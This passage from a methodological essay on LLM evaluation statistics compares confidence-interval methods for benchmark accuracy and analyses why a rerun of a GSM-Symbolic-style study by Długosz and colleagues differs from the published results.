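The calculations so far also assume that estimates are normally distributed and that researchers know the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tests how well intervals work when these assumptions may not hold. Its simulations drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, generated 200 artificial benchmarks of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For all 80,000 benchmarks, the researchers calculated several kinds of interval and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

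With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the answers, were also too narrow. Both were much worse on smaller benchmarks. The problem is easiest to see near 100% accuracy. If a language model answers all 100 questions correctly, the normal approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample is also perfect. The Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

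The recommended replacement depends on the comparison:

| Data | Recommended interval |
|---|---|
| One accuracy, independent questions | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| One accuracy, questions in clusters | Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy |
| Two language models, different questions | Bayesian interval for the difference or odds ratio |
| Two language models, same questions | Bayesian model with correlated answers |

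The Bayesian interval for one accuracy can be computed in a single line of code. With 88 correct answers out of 100, the plausible accuracies follow a beta distribution with parameters 88 + 1 and 12 + 1, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For clustered data, the researchers draw many values for the overall accuracy and for how much clusters differ, weight each pair by how well it explains the data, and take the percentiles of the weighted accuracies. On small benchmarks, this method had the right coverage, while ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow.

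The Bayesian methods had an advantage in these tests because the artificial data came from the same distributions that the methods assumed. In further simulations with mismatched distributions, their coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal approximation's.

None of the simulations resampled whole templates and refitted a mixed model, so they don't directly measure how reliable Długosz and colleagues' intervals are. They are still a reason for caution, because the bootstrap has only 100 templates to resample. If it had the same 92.5% coverage, its intervals would be about 9% too narrow. Correcting for that would raise the p-values of Gemma-7b-it and Mathstral-7B from 0.043 and 0.042 to about 0.065. The other six significant results would stay below 0.05, though Gemma-2b's would be only just below. The true shortfall could be larger or smaller.

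Researchers can measure the false-positive rate by simulating data with no average accuracy difference between originals and variants. If the rate is 8% instead of 5%, they can lower the significance threshold until the rate is 5%. A Bayesian mixed model is the closest equivalent to the recommended clustered method for data with one original and 50 variants per template.

### Why the rerun differs from the published results

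Accuracy in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues differed from the published results by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the variants. The drop from originals to variants differed by up to 24 points. The changes in the drop had no consistent direction. On average, drops were only 0.5 points smaller in the rerun, but the changes had a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

Sampling error can't explain these changes. Both studies used the same 100 original problems and the same 5,000 variants, so a hard set of problems would have been hard in both.

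Errors in the published table explain the largest changes in the drop. Five base models have variant scores that appear to be copies, including Gemma-7b, with a 24-point change, and Llama-3-8B, with a 21-point change. Without these five, the standard deviation of the changes falls from 8.3 to 4.4 points (calculated), and the largest change is 8.7 points, for Phi-2.

The remaining changes must come from the model files, the prompts or the software. The original study didn't record which versions of the files it used, so the rerun used the latest ones. The changes for Mistral's four general-purpose models may share a cause, since all four scored lower in the rerun on both sets, by 4 to 11 points on the originals and 3 to 8 on the variants. A change that affects both sets about equally mostly cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the drop from originals to variants can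 be more stable than the scores.

The template bootstrap doesn't include any of this variation. It resamples one table of answers from one run, so its interval describes a particular model file with a particular prompt. A claim about "Phi-2" in general needs a wider interval. If the 4.4-point spread reflects equal and independent variation in each run, a single run contributes about 4.4/√2 ≈ 3.1 points. Combined with the sampling error of 3.5, this gives a standard error of about 4.7 points and raises the detectable drop from 9.8 to about 13 points. The assumption is crude, because a new model file may differ permanently from the old one.

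Separate experiments can tell these sources apart:

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors in the tables | Recalculate the accuracies from the saved answers |
| Software and hardware | Run the same model file and prompt twice |
| Model version | Run an older and a newer file with the same prompt |
| Prompt | Run the same file with small changes in formatting |
| Choice of problems | Write templates from new GSM8K problems |

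The first four take little compute, since each run of a small model needs only 5,100 answers. Długosz and colleagues list the exact version of every file they used, so other researchers can start from the same files.

Only the last tests whether the drop extends to other grade-school problems. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology: a replication should use new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new people, in case the original result depended on the particular stimuli. The four instruction-tuned models with significant drops in the rerun lost 7.8 points on average, compared with 7.7 in the published table. That agreement shows that the result is reproducible on these questions, but both studies would have found the same misleading drop if the 100 originals happened to be unusually easy for their templates.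 GSM8K's test set has 1,219 problems that GSM-Symbolic did not use, enough to make the 380 or 730 templates needed to detect a 5-point drop.
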